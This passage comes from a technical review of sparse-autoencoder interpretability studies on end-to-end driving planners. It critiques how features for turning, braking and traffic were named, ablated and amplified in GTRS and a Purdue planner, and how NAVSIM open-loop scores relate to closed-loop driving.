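| TopK (chosen) | 256 | 64 | 0% | 0.995 | 0.845 | 0.910 | 0.497 |
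| TopK | 1,024 | 64 | 6.9% | 0.990 | 0.801 | 0.893 | 0.510 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 128 | 4.5% | 0.992 | 0.760 | 0.903 | 0.552 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | 64 | 23.8% | 0.990 | 0.615 | 0.882 | 0.494 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 16% | 0.996 | 0.785 | 0.911 | 0.524 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 16.3% | 0.873 | 0.532 | 0.444 | 0.151 |
| Matryoshka and archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 22.1% | 0.905 | 0.536 | 0.640 | 0.238 |

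Motzkus and Bernhard chose the TopK SAE with 256 features. They wanted enough features for the important ones to separate, but not so many that information about the ego state would spread across several features or that features would memorise scenes. This SAE had no dead features and the highest ego correlation. Its explained variance and probing results were nearly equal to those of the large Matryoshka SAE.

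Ego correlation is an odd way to choose an SAE for finding manoeuvres. The planner receives speed, acceleration and route command as inputs, so the measure favours SAEs with features that merely copy an input.

The penalty for memorised scenes is also mild. An SAE with perfect probes could score 0.910 even if its scenario accuracy were 45 percentage points above chance, since 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09. An SAE with no memorisation but imperfect probes could get the same score, and Motzkus and Bernhard publish only the combined score. They attribute the poor results of the archetypal SAEs to memorisation, but these SAEs also lose about a tenth of the variation in the vectors, which alone could explain their low scores.

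The SAE that Motzkus and Bernhard chose may not expand the GTRS vector at all. If the vector has about 256 numbers, the SAE has no more features than the layer has coordinates, and a quarter of those features are active at a time. That leaves little room to undo superposition, so the layer's own coordinates might be just as easy to name, but Motzkus and Bernhard don't compare the two.

### Naming a feature

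To name a feature, Motzkus and Bernhard began with the scenes in which it was most active and looked for what they had in common. They also looked at the scenes in which it contributed most to the planner's score, because a feature can be active without affecting the choice of path.

Examining features one at a time is slow, so the researchers grouped features that tended to be active together. One cluster was active at junctions and lane markings, another when the car was following other traffic, and a third on straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type or colour. The clusters show that the features have some order, but of the examples described, only following other traffic comes close to a manoeuvre. The others describe places or cues, such as a straight road or a car ahead.

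The next step was to trace each feature back to the camera image with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the score of the chosen path and divides it among the elements of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i=\frac{z_iw_i}{\sum_j z_jw_j}\,R_{out}$$

$R_{out}$ is the relevance to be divided, $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. If a path has a score of 0.8 and three features contribute 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4 to it, those contributions are their relevances. The third feature lowers the path's score, however active it is. To find what in the image a feature responds to, Motzkus and Bernhard kept its relevance, set the relevance of all other features to zero, and continued the division back through the network to the pixels.

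They warn that the resulting heat maps can mislead. A feature for lighting or weather has no particular location in the image, and one that depends on the car's speed may not come from the image at all. In GTRS, the design of the image network also tends to produce high relevance in the middle of the image, whatever the feature represents. The maps therefore work best for checking a feature's name when other evidence already supports it.

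Removing inputs gave a clearer result. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed iPad's rear camera, the activations of its features didn't change, and they found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera. This matters for lane changes, when a driver should know what is coming from behind. But the result doesn't depend on naming any feature, and comparing iPad's chosen paths with and without the camera would probably have shown the same thing.

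### A left-turn cue on a straight path

Motzkus and Bernhard explain one GTRS decision in detail. The car is behind another vehicle at a place where it could turn left, and the planner chooses to go straight on. They ranked the features by the product of activation and relevance, and described the top four:

- Features 191 and 170 respond to traffic ahead.
- Feature 38 responds to a car in front on roads with a similar layout.
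- Feature 162, the one for yellow road markings, is strongly active but has negative relevance for the chosen path.

Feature 162's activity for a straight path is some evidence that it doesn't merely encode the shape of a left-going one.

It is less clear that feature 162 favours turning left. Its negative relevance for the straight path shows only that the feature lowered that path's score, and it might have lowered the scores of the left-going paths just as much. GTRS scores thousands of candidates in every scene, so it would be easy to check this by computing the feature's relevance for the left-going ones. Motzkus and Bernhard don't give those values, or the route command in the scene.

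Motzkus and Bernhard's explanation of features 191 and 170 is also uncertain. They believe that the left and right halves of the input image come from two time steps, so the two features respond to the same car at different moments. But Li and colleagues' GTRS joins the front view with cropped views from the front-left and front-right cameras. Unless Motzkus and Bernhard used a version with a different input, the features may respond to the car's position in the image rather than to time.

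### From features to scoring heads

A single scene can't show what a feature usually does, so Motzkus and Bernhard used circuit analysis, a search for the small set of connections inside a network that accounts for a particular behaviour. Here, the connections run from the sparse features to the heads of GTRS. The analysis has three steps.

The first is a quick estimate of each feature's effect on each head. If $f_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $\bar z_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$, the estimate for one input is

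$$\alpha_{h,i}=\frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i-\bar z_i)$$

Suppose a feature's activation is 3, its average activation is 1, and the traffic-light head's output rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect is 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. This is an approximation, because the slope may change between 1 and 3.

The second step sets each feature to its average and measures the effect exactly. This is slower than estimating, so Motzkus and Bernhard did it only for the features with the largest estimates. In the example, the head's output might fall by 0.3 instead of the estimated 0.4.

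In the third step, Motzkus and Bernhard removed weak connections. For each head, they divided every feature's effect by the largest effect on that head and kept the connections above a threshold.

They applied this procedure to the cluster of "car ahead" features, using the ten scenes in which each feature was most active. The features were connected to every head, including those for progress, the drivable area and lane keeping. This is plausible because a car ahead limits how far the vehicle can travel and usually marks a safe line to follow.

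But the third step makes this result less informative than it looks, because the largest effect on a head, divided by itself, is always 1. Every head therefore keeps at least one connection, even if all the effects on it are tiny. If Motzkus and Bernhard compared effects only within the selected cluster, any cluster of features would have appeared connected to every head.

The clearest example of a suspicious connection is feature 58, which responds to a car close ahead but also affects the predicted traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard think GTRS learned this correlation because a car that is close ahead has often stopped at a light or a junction. If so, the planner's score for whether a path obeys the light depends partly on the queue, and it could be wrong when the first car in the queue runs a red light.

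This explanation is reasonable, but it needs another test that compares scenes with a close car and no traffic light to scenes with a light and no car. In NAVSIM, GTRS almost never breaks a traffic-light rule (its average score for this was 0.9987 with the SAE in place), and the head gives its highest score when there is no light. So a connection to this head could remain after the third step and still hardly ever change which path the planner chooses.

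A different comparison better supports the name "car ahead". When Motzkus and Bernhard repeated the analysis for candidates that would probably run into the car in front, the same features had a much stronger influence on the heads for collisions and time to collision. Features that represent a car ahead should matter most for paths that would hit it. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the difference without giving numbers.

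### Removing three features

The last experiment in the study tested whether these methods could improve the planner. Motzkus and Bernhard chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads. They also chose features 59 and 71, which were correlated with it and affected several heads too. They then set all three to zero for every candidate in every scene and left the rest of GTRS unchanged.

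| | SAE only | Three features removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended NAVSIM score | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

The new NAVSIM score is also higher than the 0.524 of the original GTRS planner without an SAE. In the examples Motzkus and Bernhard show, the ablation shifts the planner from risky paths that cover a lot of ground to more moderate ones that keep to the current lane.

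However, the result shows little about what the three features represent, because Motzkus and Bernhard don't name them. Their reason for suspecting feature 177 is also weak. Most heads predict that a path will be free of violations, so any feature that detects danger, such as a pedestrian detector, should lower several scores at once and would look just as suspicious.

The three features may together encode something like a preference for making progress. The loss of progress and the change of paths after their removal both fit this interpretation. One could test it by amplifying the features and checking whether GTRS picks faster and riskier paths, but Motzkus and Bernhard report only the removal.

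### Other explanations for the higher score

The gain of 0.096 from removing the three features is smaller than the differences in score between SAEs with nothing removed. Nine of the twelve SAEs preserved more than 96% of the variation in the vectors, and the planner's score with them ranged from 0.418 to 0.552, a spread of 0.134. The 0.552 came from the TopK SAE with 1,024 features and 128 active at once, and is already better than the original planner's score. The score after removing the three features is only about 0.04 higher.

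The 256-feature SAE's gain may arise because GTRS chooses among thousands of paths, many nearly identical. A small error in the rebuilt vectors can change which path it picks, and some errors happen to favour safer paths. Motzkus and Bernhard give one result per SAE. Training the 256-feature SAE several times with different random starting values would show how much of the gain could be luck.

The starting point for the ablation also looks unusually poor. With the SAE in place, GTRS stayed on the drivable area in about 75% of cases, and this was still below 88% after the ablation. Li and colleagues report 95–98% for single GTRS models on the real images of NAVSIM's hard test set, and 89–91% on its artificial images. The SAE may have damaged the planner's ability to stay on the road, and removing the three features may have undone part of that damage. The separate scores for GTRS without an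 SAE would settle this, but Motzkus and Bernhard give only the total.

Different test scenes could also explain the discrepancy, since Motzkus and Bernhard don't say which part of NAVSIM they used. They report a total of 0.524 for the original planner, higher than the 0.417 to 0.453 that Li and colleagues report for single models on the hard set. Cao and colleagues discourage unofficial versions of the second benchmark because small differences in the procedure can change the scores.

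Motzkus and Bernhard don't say which scenes they used to choose the three features. If they used the same scenes for scoring, the gain is probably too high, because the features may work well on those scenes partly by chance. This mistake is easy to make with NAVSIM's first version, which has no standard validation set. *S2Planner* (2026) recommends setting aside whole drives from the training data for such decisions.

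The reported results also include no comparison with random triples of features. There are about 2.76 million ways to choose three features from 256. Removing a hundred random triples, matched to the chosen one for how often their features fire, would show how unusual a gain of 0.096 is. If it is very unusual, that would be good evidence for the circuit analysis. But if many random triples also made GTRS slower and raised its score, the analysis would have added little. Matching for frequency matters because the SAE has 64 features active at once. If feature 177 is active for most candidates, setting it to zero is a large disturbance.

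A simpler way to make this kind of planner keep to the road is to change the weights in its cost function. Li, Wang and colleagues did this with Hydra-MDP on NAVSIM's standard test set, raising the drivable-area score from 91.7 to 96.1 and the total score from 83.0 to 85.7. The progress score also rose slightly, from 77.6 to 77.8, so the planner did not become more cautious. The change required no SAE or named features. Showing that ablation is a useful repair would require comparing it with new weights for the same version of GTRS.

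### Why NAVSIM is not a closed-loop test

Motzkus and Bernhard describe the ablation as a way to improve closed-loop behaviour, but NAVSIM results can't establish that. In NAVSIM's first version, the planner produces a four-second path from one recorded moment and can't revise it, while the other traffic moves as recorded. Because the planner gets no feedback from its own driving, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the benchmark as an open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics.

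The second version comes closer. Cao and colleagues prepared artificial camera images from positions around where the human driver was after four seconds. The planner plans again from each position, and the positions nearest the end of its first plan count most. Other vehicles also react to the car. In a comparison of 83 planners, the two-stage score accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, against 70% for a single stage. The test still covers only two four-second stretches and uses images rendered in advance. Motzkus and Bernhard report the extended score but don't say whether they ran the second stage.

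The missing feedback matters here because the ablation slowed the car, reducing its progress by about 16% relative to its earlier value. A car that hesitates at a junction for four seconds loses a little progress in NAVSIM, but on a real route it may miss its gap in the traffic and never complete the turn.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the NAVSIM scores of eight planners with their results in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the simulator CARLA. Of the separate NAVSIM scores, progress predicted the closed-loop ranking best, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with only 0.45 for the collision score. SafeDrive had the best safety scores of the eight but fell from third place in NAVSIM to fifth in Bench2Drive, which penalises driving too slowly.

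They attribute SafeDrive's drop in rank to its caution. That can't be the whole explanation, because SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than two of the planners that overtook it. Eight planners are a small sample, and a correlation across planners may not hold when a single planner is changed. Still, the comparison gives a reason to doubt that the ablated GTRS, which makes less progress and commits fewer violations, would do better on a whole route.

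Guo and colleagues trained a version of iPad for Bench2Drive, where it completed 35.9% of the routes within the time limit and without a violation. In that simulator, a researcher could remove a feature from the model that seems to favour left turns, let the car drive up to a junction, and see whether it still completes the turn.

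## Sparse features for turning, speed and braking in a single-camera planner

Gagvani and colleagues at Purdue University found features in their planner's query that, unlike those in GTRS, can change the shape of the proposed paths themselves. They grouped features that fire together, edited camera images to see which features responded, and amplified features one at a time, using recorded drives for every test.

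### From the query to a path

A small network turns the planner's final 384-number query into 50 sequences of controls. Each sequence gives an acceleration $a$ and a yaw rate $\omega$ for every quarter of a second over the next five seconds. A simple motion model then converts the controls into positions:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+v_t\cos\theta_t\,\Delta t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+v_t\sin\theta_t\,\Delta t$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\omega_t\,\Delta t,\qquad v_{t+1}=\max(v_t+a_t\,\Delta t,\;0)$$

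Here $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ is the heading and $\Delta t$ is 0.25 seconds. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a constant acceleration of −2 metres per second squared travels about 26 metres and stops after five seconds.

The starting speed and heading come directly from the ego state. If every control is zero, the car continues in a straight line at its current speed, so the query only has to supply braking, acceleration and turning. The query is therefore a promising place to look for manoeuvres.

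During training, only the five proposals closest to the recorded path count towards the loss for generating paths, so the other 45 can cover different possibilities. A separate scoring network learns to predict each proposal's average displacement error, its mean distance from the recorded path over the five seconds.

The planner does well enough on open-loop measures to be worth studying. Its chosen path was on average 1.40 metres from the recorded one, against 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three similar planners, including a retrained version of GTRS. It also did slightly better than GTRS on a score based on human judgement (7.765 out of 10 against 7.688). Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced this score in *WOD-E2E*. They had people rate three possible paths at a critical moment in each recording, and a planner gets the highest rating among the paths it stays close to. The best planner they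 list scored 7.986.

### A route command taken from the car's future

The recordings also come from Xu and colleagues at Waymo. Each lasts 20 seconds and shows an uncommon situation, such as roadworks, debris on the road or a pedestrian behaving unexpectedly. Turns at junctions make up about 30% of the data and lane changes 10.3%.

Xu and colleagues derived the route commands in this dataset afterwards from where the car went in the next ten seconds, not from a navigation system. A "left" command therefore means that the car did turn left within those ten seconds. Suppose a car waits 15 seconds at a red light before turning left. The command would presumably be "straight" at first and change to "left" only when the turn was less than ten seconds away. A planner could then learn that a stationary car with a "left" command is about to move, without using the color of the light.

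The command doesn't cover lane changes or speed, so a feature for lane changes would have to draw on the image and the ego state. That would make it better evidence of a learned manoeuvre than a left-turn feature, but Gagvani and colleagues don't report a lane-change feature.

### Grouping features that fire together

Gagvani and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the query after each of the four transformer blocks, and mostly analysed the last. They used the recipe from *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot arms. Following that recipe, they made the code the same width as the query, because Swann and colleagues found that wider codes mainly added features that never fire. They also divided each activation vector by its length before encoding it, so the code reflects the query's direction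 and not its length.

To group the features, Gagvani and colleagues used all 106,360 validation frames:

1. They recorded whether each feature fired in each frame, ignoring how strongly.
2. They kept the features that fired in between 0.5% and 50% of frames. This removed 125 rare features, 44 of which never fired at all, and one very common feature. It left 258.
3. They calculated the correlation between every pair of these on-off records and linked the pairs with a correlation of at least 0.35. Two features that each fire in 10% of frames reach this threshold if they fire together in about 4.2% of frames, compared with 1% by chance.
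4. They treated every connected set of three or more features as a group.

This produced four groups containing 161 features, and left 97 ungrouped. For each group, Gagvani and colleagues then examined the 50 frames with the highest total activation. Speed and braking are in standard deviations from the average of all validation frames:

| Group | Features | Route command in the top 50 frames | Speed | Braking |
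|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow straight | 64 | straight (100%) | −1.04 | −0.52 |
| Left | 36 | left (100%) | −1.07 | +2.00 |
| Fast straight | 34 | straight (100%) | +0.98 | −0.30 |
| Right | 27 | right (100%) | −1.04 | +1.12 |

The groups depend somewhat on the threshold. At 0.20, almost all the features merge into one group of 238. At 0.40, the same four groups remain with 43, 27, 29 and 23 of their original features, and two tiny groups appear. A different clustering method, which needs no threshold, gave 94.3% of the features the same label.

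The perfect agreement in the top 50 frames is weaker evidence, because those frames could all come from one five-second stretch at a single junction. The validation frames come from only 479 recordings, at ten frames per second, and Gagvani and colleagues don't mention any limit on how many frames one recording could contribute.

It is also doubtful that the left and right groups represent turning. Their top frames show slow or stationary cars, and in one place Gagvani and colleagues call the groups "stopped left turn" and "stopped right turn". Three groups have almost the same average speed, just over one standard deviation below the mean. Since speed can't fall below zero, that value may correspond to a stationary car. If so, the features in the left group are most active when the car has the command to turn left but is still waiting to begin.

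### Recovering the route command

Gagvani and colleagues also tested whether the groups could predict the route command in each validation frame. They predicted the command that usually went with the group with the highest average activation. The predictions were correct for 99.8% of straight commands, 92.9% of left commands and 86.4% of right commands, or 98.3% overall.

The paper presents this as the SAE recovering the command without supervision. The grouping did not use the command, but the planner receives it as an input. The layer that creates the query is linear, so each command adds its own fixed vector to the query before the planner processes the image. An SAE picks out directions that recur in many inputs, and one of these three vectors is present in every frame. Even a planner with random weights might produce similar groups, and training an SAE on one would show how much of the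 result comes from learning to drive.

The overall accuracy of 98.3% also depends heavily on straight driving. The three separate accuracies can combine to 98.3% only if the command was "straight" in about 78–89% of frames, so always predicting "straight" would have been correct that often. The unweighted average of the three accuracies is 93.0%.

The same objection applies to the two groups for straight driving. Speed is part of the ego state, so the first version of the query already differs between slow and fast driving.

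The mistakes could be more informative than the correct predictions. In 13.6% of frames with a command to turn right, the most active group was associated with another command. If the turn is still several seconds away in most of these frames, the code reflects both the command and how close the car is to turning. That would be some evidence that the code represents the manoeuvre, but Gagvani and colleagues don't analyse these frames.

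### How much of the code comes from the image

A better guide is the test in which Gagvani and colleagues ran the same images with different route commands and ego histories. These are its full results, as shares of the variance in the sparse code:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Route command | 26.1% |
| Ego history | 24.0% |
| Command and ego history in combination | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
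| Image and command in combination | 7.2% |
| Image and ego history in combination | 6.9% |
| All three in combination | 4.4% |

The first three rows don't involve the image and add up to 67.0%. The four terms that do involve it add up to 32.8%.

The combined terms, or interactions, measure how far the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a feature might have an activation of 1 when the command is left and the image shows a junction, and 0 otherwise. If the four combinations of command and image are equally common, a third of the feature's variance belongs to the command, a third to the image and a third to their interaction. A feature that copied the command would have all its variance in the first row. An engineer looking for a left-turn feature should therefore want a large interaction between image and command, but this interaction accounts for only 7.2% of the variance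 in the code as a whole.

Gagvani and colleagues correctly argue that the three interactions with the image would be zero if the features only copied the command and the ego state. But some of the 18.5% in these interactions may come from the SAE rather than the planner. Even if the query were just the sum of a vector for the command and a vector for the image, dividing it by its length would make the effect of each part depend on the other. The TopK rule has a similar effect, because a feature can drop out of the code when others become stronger. Measuring the same shares in the query itself would avoid this problem.

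The test design may also understate the role of the image, because each command appeared equally often, whereas most frames in the dataset have a straight command. If the command varied less, the image would probably account for more of the total.

### Adding red lights, stop signs and pedestrians

To find features that respond to particular things in the scene, Gagvani and colleagues changed the camera image and left the command and ego state alone. They started with 1,000 validation frames:

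1. An object detector listed what was in the image.
2. A small vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, proposed at most one change from a fixed list. For example, it was supposed to add a pedestrian only where a crossing was visible.
3. An image-editing model carried out the change.
4. The planner ran on both versions, and the SAE encoded both queries.

The model found a suitable change for 615 frames. There were 193 changes from a green light to a red one, 95 from red to green, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs. The other 136 changes included adding or removing traffic lights and removing stop signs.

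In one example, changing a green light to red in the image changed the planned path from driving on to a complete stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. Only the image changed, so the planner and the features whose activations changed must have been responding to it. This is stronger evidence that features respond to the image than the groups provide, since the groups could have come from the command and the ego state alone.

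Some edits failed. In one image, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. In another, it added a pedestrian on the pavement, well away from the car's path. A third edit produced a clear stop sign, but the planner shortened its path only slightly. Gagvani and colleagues show these failures but don't say how common they were.

The editing model redraws the image and can change more than the instruction asks for, as with the deleted cars. A feature that responds to an image with an added stop sign may therefore be responding to the sign or to a side effect of editing. Adding an object unrelated to driving, such as a litter bin, would give a baseline for such side effects.

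Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) also found erratic responses to edited images. In *What Do They See?*, they removed single objects from 210 recorded scenes and measured how far the path planned by NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 moved. Removing a traffic light moved it by 0.48 metres on average, more than removing a car (0.35 metres), although lights take up much less of the image. Removing a red light had over three times the effect of removing a green one. But when they repeated the test with different random seeds, only about 6% of objects kept the same rank within their scene, and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. Alpamayo 1 generates its paths partly at random, which probably explains much of this instability. Gagvani and colleagues' planner doesn't, but their image editor may well produce a different picture each time.

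The three edits that should stop the car could also be used to look for features that represent stopping rather than a particular object. A feature for stopping should respond to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, and its activation should fall when a red light turns green, whereas a red-light detector should not respond to pedestrians. Gagvani and colleagues had the edits needed to check this, but they don't say which features responded to all three.

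### From a red light to the brakes

They checked whether the features that respond to these edits also affect braking. For each of the three edits, they selected the features that responded most and compared each feature's average change in activation with the change in braking when they amplified it by hand. Amplifying a feature that rises when a light turns red should make the planned path brake harder, while amplifying one that falls should reduce braking.

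The directions matched in 61% of cases, and the correlation between the two quantities was 0.172, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Gagvani and colleagues describe the agreement as consistently positive, but acknowledge among their limitations that it is moderate and that some features which respond to an edit don't affect braking as expected.

Even 61% agreement may be close to chance. The paper's text doesn't give the number of cases. With 30 independent cases, chance alone would produce agreement at least this high about one time in six, and with 100 cases less than one time in fifty. These figures assume that chance agreement is 50%, but it may be higher. If 70% of the selected features rise after an edit, and amplifying 70% of them increases braking, the directions will match in 58% of cases even if the two effects are unrelated (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

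The paper also doesn't define the "successful" edits over which it averaged the activation changes. If an edit counted as successful only when it changed the planned path, the selection would have favoured features connected with braking from the start.

### Measuring what one feature controls

Gagvani and colleagues amplified each of the 340 features that fired at least once in the validation frames. For each feature, they took the 64 frames in which it was most active and raised it in three steps, up to $\alpha = 2$. At each step they measured six properties of the output: the chosen path's final sideways displacement, curvature, braking and acceleration; the spread of the 50 proposals; and the score margin, which is the gap between the two best scores.

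For each feature and property, they calculated four numbers:

- **Effect size** is the average change at the highest step, divided by the property's standard deviation over all validation frames.
- **Monotonicity** is the rank correlation between the amount of amplification and the property, averaged over the 64 frames. It is 1 if every step increases the property in every frame.
- **Consistency** is the share of frames that clearly follow the average direction of the effect.
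- **Selectivity** is the size of this effect as a share of the feature's effects on all six properties.

The product of the four, ignoring signs, is the control score. These features had the highest scores, among those with a consistency of at least 0.5:

| Property | Feature | Effect size | Monotonicity | Consistency | Selectivity | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 137 | +0.715 | 0.941 | 1.000 | 0.715 | 0.481 |
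| Sideways displacement | 326 | +0.431 | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.848 | 0.330 |
| Curvature | 118 | +0.472 | 0.509 | 0.641 | 0.736 | 0.113 |
| Proposal spread | 250 | +0.651 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.629 | 0.410 |
| Score margin | 228 | +3.028 | 0.959 | 0.828 | 0.599 | 1.440 |

Amplifying feature 137 increased braking in the planned path in all 64 frames and had much less effect on the path's other properties. Selectivity is a useful measure here because a feature that changed every property would score badly.

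But the study doesn't compare the SAE's features with random directions. A small push in almost any direction tends to change a network's output smoothly, and therefore monotonically, so high monotonicity alone doesn't show that the SAE's features are special. The table also shows only the best of 340 features for each property, and the best of 340 random directions might do well too.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot arms from the same university, did include random features. In the OpenVLA model, removing single features that tracked events such as grasping lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while the rate was 68.7% after removing random features. But in another model, π0.5, amplifying a randomly chosen feature made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and the arm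 still completed the task in all 30 trials. A researcher who didn't know the feature had been chosen at random might have presented it as a "lifting feature".

Jin and colleagues also checked whether inserting an SAE harms a model even when no feature is changed. At three of the four OpenVLA layers they tested, the SAE preserved more than 99% of the variation in the activations, yet the arm's success rate fell from 68% to 35% or less. Inserting an SAE hardly harmed the π0.5 model. Gagvani and colleagues pass the reconstructed query to the rest of the planner but don't report how accurate the reconstruction is or how well the planner drives with it.

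The test uses the 64 frames where a feature is most active, so its activation is already near the highest in the dataset. Adding at least two more standard deviations will usually take it beyond anything the planner has encountered. The test also can't show whether switching the feature on in other frames would produce the same behaviour, because the feature is already on in these 64.

### A fast-driving feature that makes the car brake

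Amplifying feature 137 makes the car brake, although the feature belongs to the group for fast straight driving, whose top frames involve slightly less braking than average. Someone who named it from the frames where its group is active would call it a cruising feature.

Feature 137 may represent the car's current speed to the rest of the planner. Raising it would then make the planner overestimate the speed, and braking would be a sensible response. Alternatively, the feature may represent a need to slow down, which arises mostly at speed because a stationary car has no need to brake. The codes from the test with swapped inputs could help decide between these explanations. If changing only the ego history from stationary to cruising switches the feature on regardless of the image, the first explanation is more likely.

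Feature 326 is the best candidate for sideways movement. Amplifying it moves the end of the path in the positive sideways direction, which is left in Waymo's coordinates. However, the feature isn't in the left group or any other group.

Feature 326 probably moves the path much less than a turn would. The standard deviation isn't given in metres, but invented figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose 15% of paths end 10 metres to the side, split evenly between left and right, and the rest end straight ahead. The standard deviation is then about 3.9 metres, so a shift of 0.431 standard deviations is about 1.7 metres, or half the width of a lane. That could be the start of a lane change, a swerve around a parked car or a slightly wider bend. Based on these results alone, "moves the path left" describes the feature better than "left turn".

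### Natural association and the effect of amplification

Features 137 and 326 were the strongest for their properties. The comparison of natural correlations with the effects of amplification gives a broader view, because it covers all 270 features that fired in at least 64 validation frames:

| Property | Same direction | Pearson correlation across features | Rank correlation across features |
|---|---|---|---|
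| Sideways displacement | 59.7% | 0.686 | 0.349 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.434 | 0.368 |
| Curvature | 40.3% | −0.289 | −0.025 |
| Proposal spread | 61.5% | 0.231 | 0.352 |
| Score margin | 58.1% | 0.233 | 0.283 |

For sideways displacement, the Pearson correlation is much higher than the rank correlation, which suggests that a few features with large effects account for much of the agreement. These features may be good controls for moving the path sideways. For a typical feature, however, the agreement is weak. Predicting that a feature active during braking would cause braking when amplified would get the direction right only slightly more often than chance.

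Curvature is the exception, since the directions disagree more often than they agree. Gagvani and colleagues blame the way they measured curvature. Their formula divides each change in heading by the distance travelled, which is close to zero when the car barely moves. If a path advances 1 centimetre per step and its heading changes by 0.01 radians each time, its curvature is 1 per metre, ten times that of a real turn with a 10-metre radius. The measure also treats left and right bends alike. Leaving out nearly stationary paths would show whether the small distances are enough to explain the disagreement.

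The braking measure has a similar weakness. It uses the planner's acceleration output before the motion model stops the speed from falling below zero, so a stationary car can register heavy braking even though its path doesn't change.

Weak agreement of this kind also appears outside driving. In language models, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs and found only a weak rank correlation (about 0.3) between how interpretable an SAE was and how useful its features were for changing the output. Swann and colleagues likewise found that many features with a clear meaning had limited or unpredictable effects on a robot arm, so the features that detect an input overlap only partly with those that affect the output.

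### Using the features to correct scores

Gagvani and colleagues also tested whether the sparse code could improve the planner. The scoring network often makes poor choices. Ranked by their true distance from the recorded path, the proposals it selects come 16.7th out of 50 on average. They therefore trained a small additional network, an adapter, to predict the error in each score from the sparse code, the proposal and the original score. The planner and the SAE stayed fixed. Adding the predicted error to each score gave a new ranking:

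| Information given to the adapter | Average rank of the chosen proposal | Reduction in displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 16.7 | none |
| Raw activations of the query | 16.2 | 2.74% |
| Code from an encoder with a random start | 16.1 | 2.86% |
| Code from the SAE | 15.6 | 3.44% |

The two controls are well chosen, and they show that most of the gain doesn't depend on the SAE. The adapter achieved 80% of the SAE version's improvement when it used raw activations instead. The SAE's advantage is about 1 centimetre on an average error of 1.40 metres. Gagvani and colleagues report a single result for each version, so it isn't clear that another training run would produce the same ranking.

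The randomly initialized encoder was the same size as the SAE's encoder and was trained together with the adapter. It made only eight passes through the data, while the SAE had already made 100. The SAE's longer training may explain some of the remaining gap.

The SAE computes the sparse code from the raw activations, so the code can't contain any information about the scene that they lack. If the advantage is real, the code must put that information in a form that a small network can use more easily. That would be useful in practice, but it is weak evidence about manoeuvres, because the adapter uses all 384 features at once and nobody has shown which ones matter.

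### Missing feedback from the road

All of Gagvani and colleagues' tests are open-loop, which is the first limitation they list. They also note that the planner has only a front camera, and that mistakes by the object detector or image editor could lead them to credit the wrong feature.

Displacement error, the measure they use to judge the planner and the adapter, is a poor guide to actual driving. Wang and colleagues, who compared NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, found a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop driving score across seven planners, which was not statistically significant. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven but the second-worst driving score. An adapter that brings the planned path 5 centimetres closer to the recording may therefore make no difference on the road.

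The lack of feedback is a more serious problem for the amplified features. In Swann and colleagues' work on simulated robot arms, one feature is active when the gripper lines up above an object, just before grasping it. When they amplified this feature throughout a task, the arm moved to the object and then hovered above it without picking it up. The full closed-loop run showed that the feature stood for one stage of the action, whereas a single planned movement would have shown only that the arm approached the object.

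A car with feature 137 amplified might also behave unexpectedly. As it braked, the lower speed would enter the ego state, and the feature's natural activity would probably fall, since its group is active at high speed. The car might stop, or settle at a lower speed and continue. With feature 326 amplified, the car might move over one lane and straighten up, keep turning until it left the road, or drift half a lane to the left and stay there. All three outcomes would begin with the same leftward bend in the first planned path.

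## Speed and direction features in motion forecasting and in models that combine vision, language and action

Many of the turn features in Gagvani and colleagues' planner may be copies of the route command. This can't happen in a motion-forecasting network, which predicts where road users will go over the next few seconds without being given their routes. It receives their recent movement, a map and the state of the traffic lights, and outputs several possible paths with a probability for each. To predict that a car at a junction will probably turn left rather than go straight, the network has to use evidence from the scene or from how the car is already moving.

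### Reading speed and direction from a forecasting network

Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, studied three forecasting networks, called Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. They used two datasets of recorded traffic: Argoverse 2, with five seconds of past movement per example, and Waymo Open Motion, with 1.1 seconds. They sorted the movements into classes:

- **Speed** is low below 25 kilometres per hour, moderate up to 50 and high above that, with a separate class for reversing.
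- **Acceleration** depends on the distance covered, divided by the distance at the initial speed. A ratio below 0.9 means decelerating, and one above 1.1 means accelerating.
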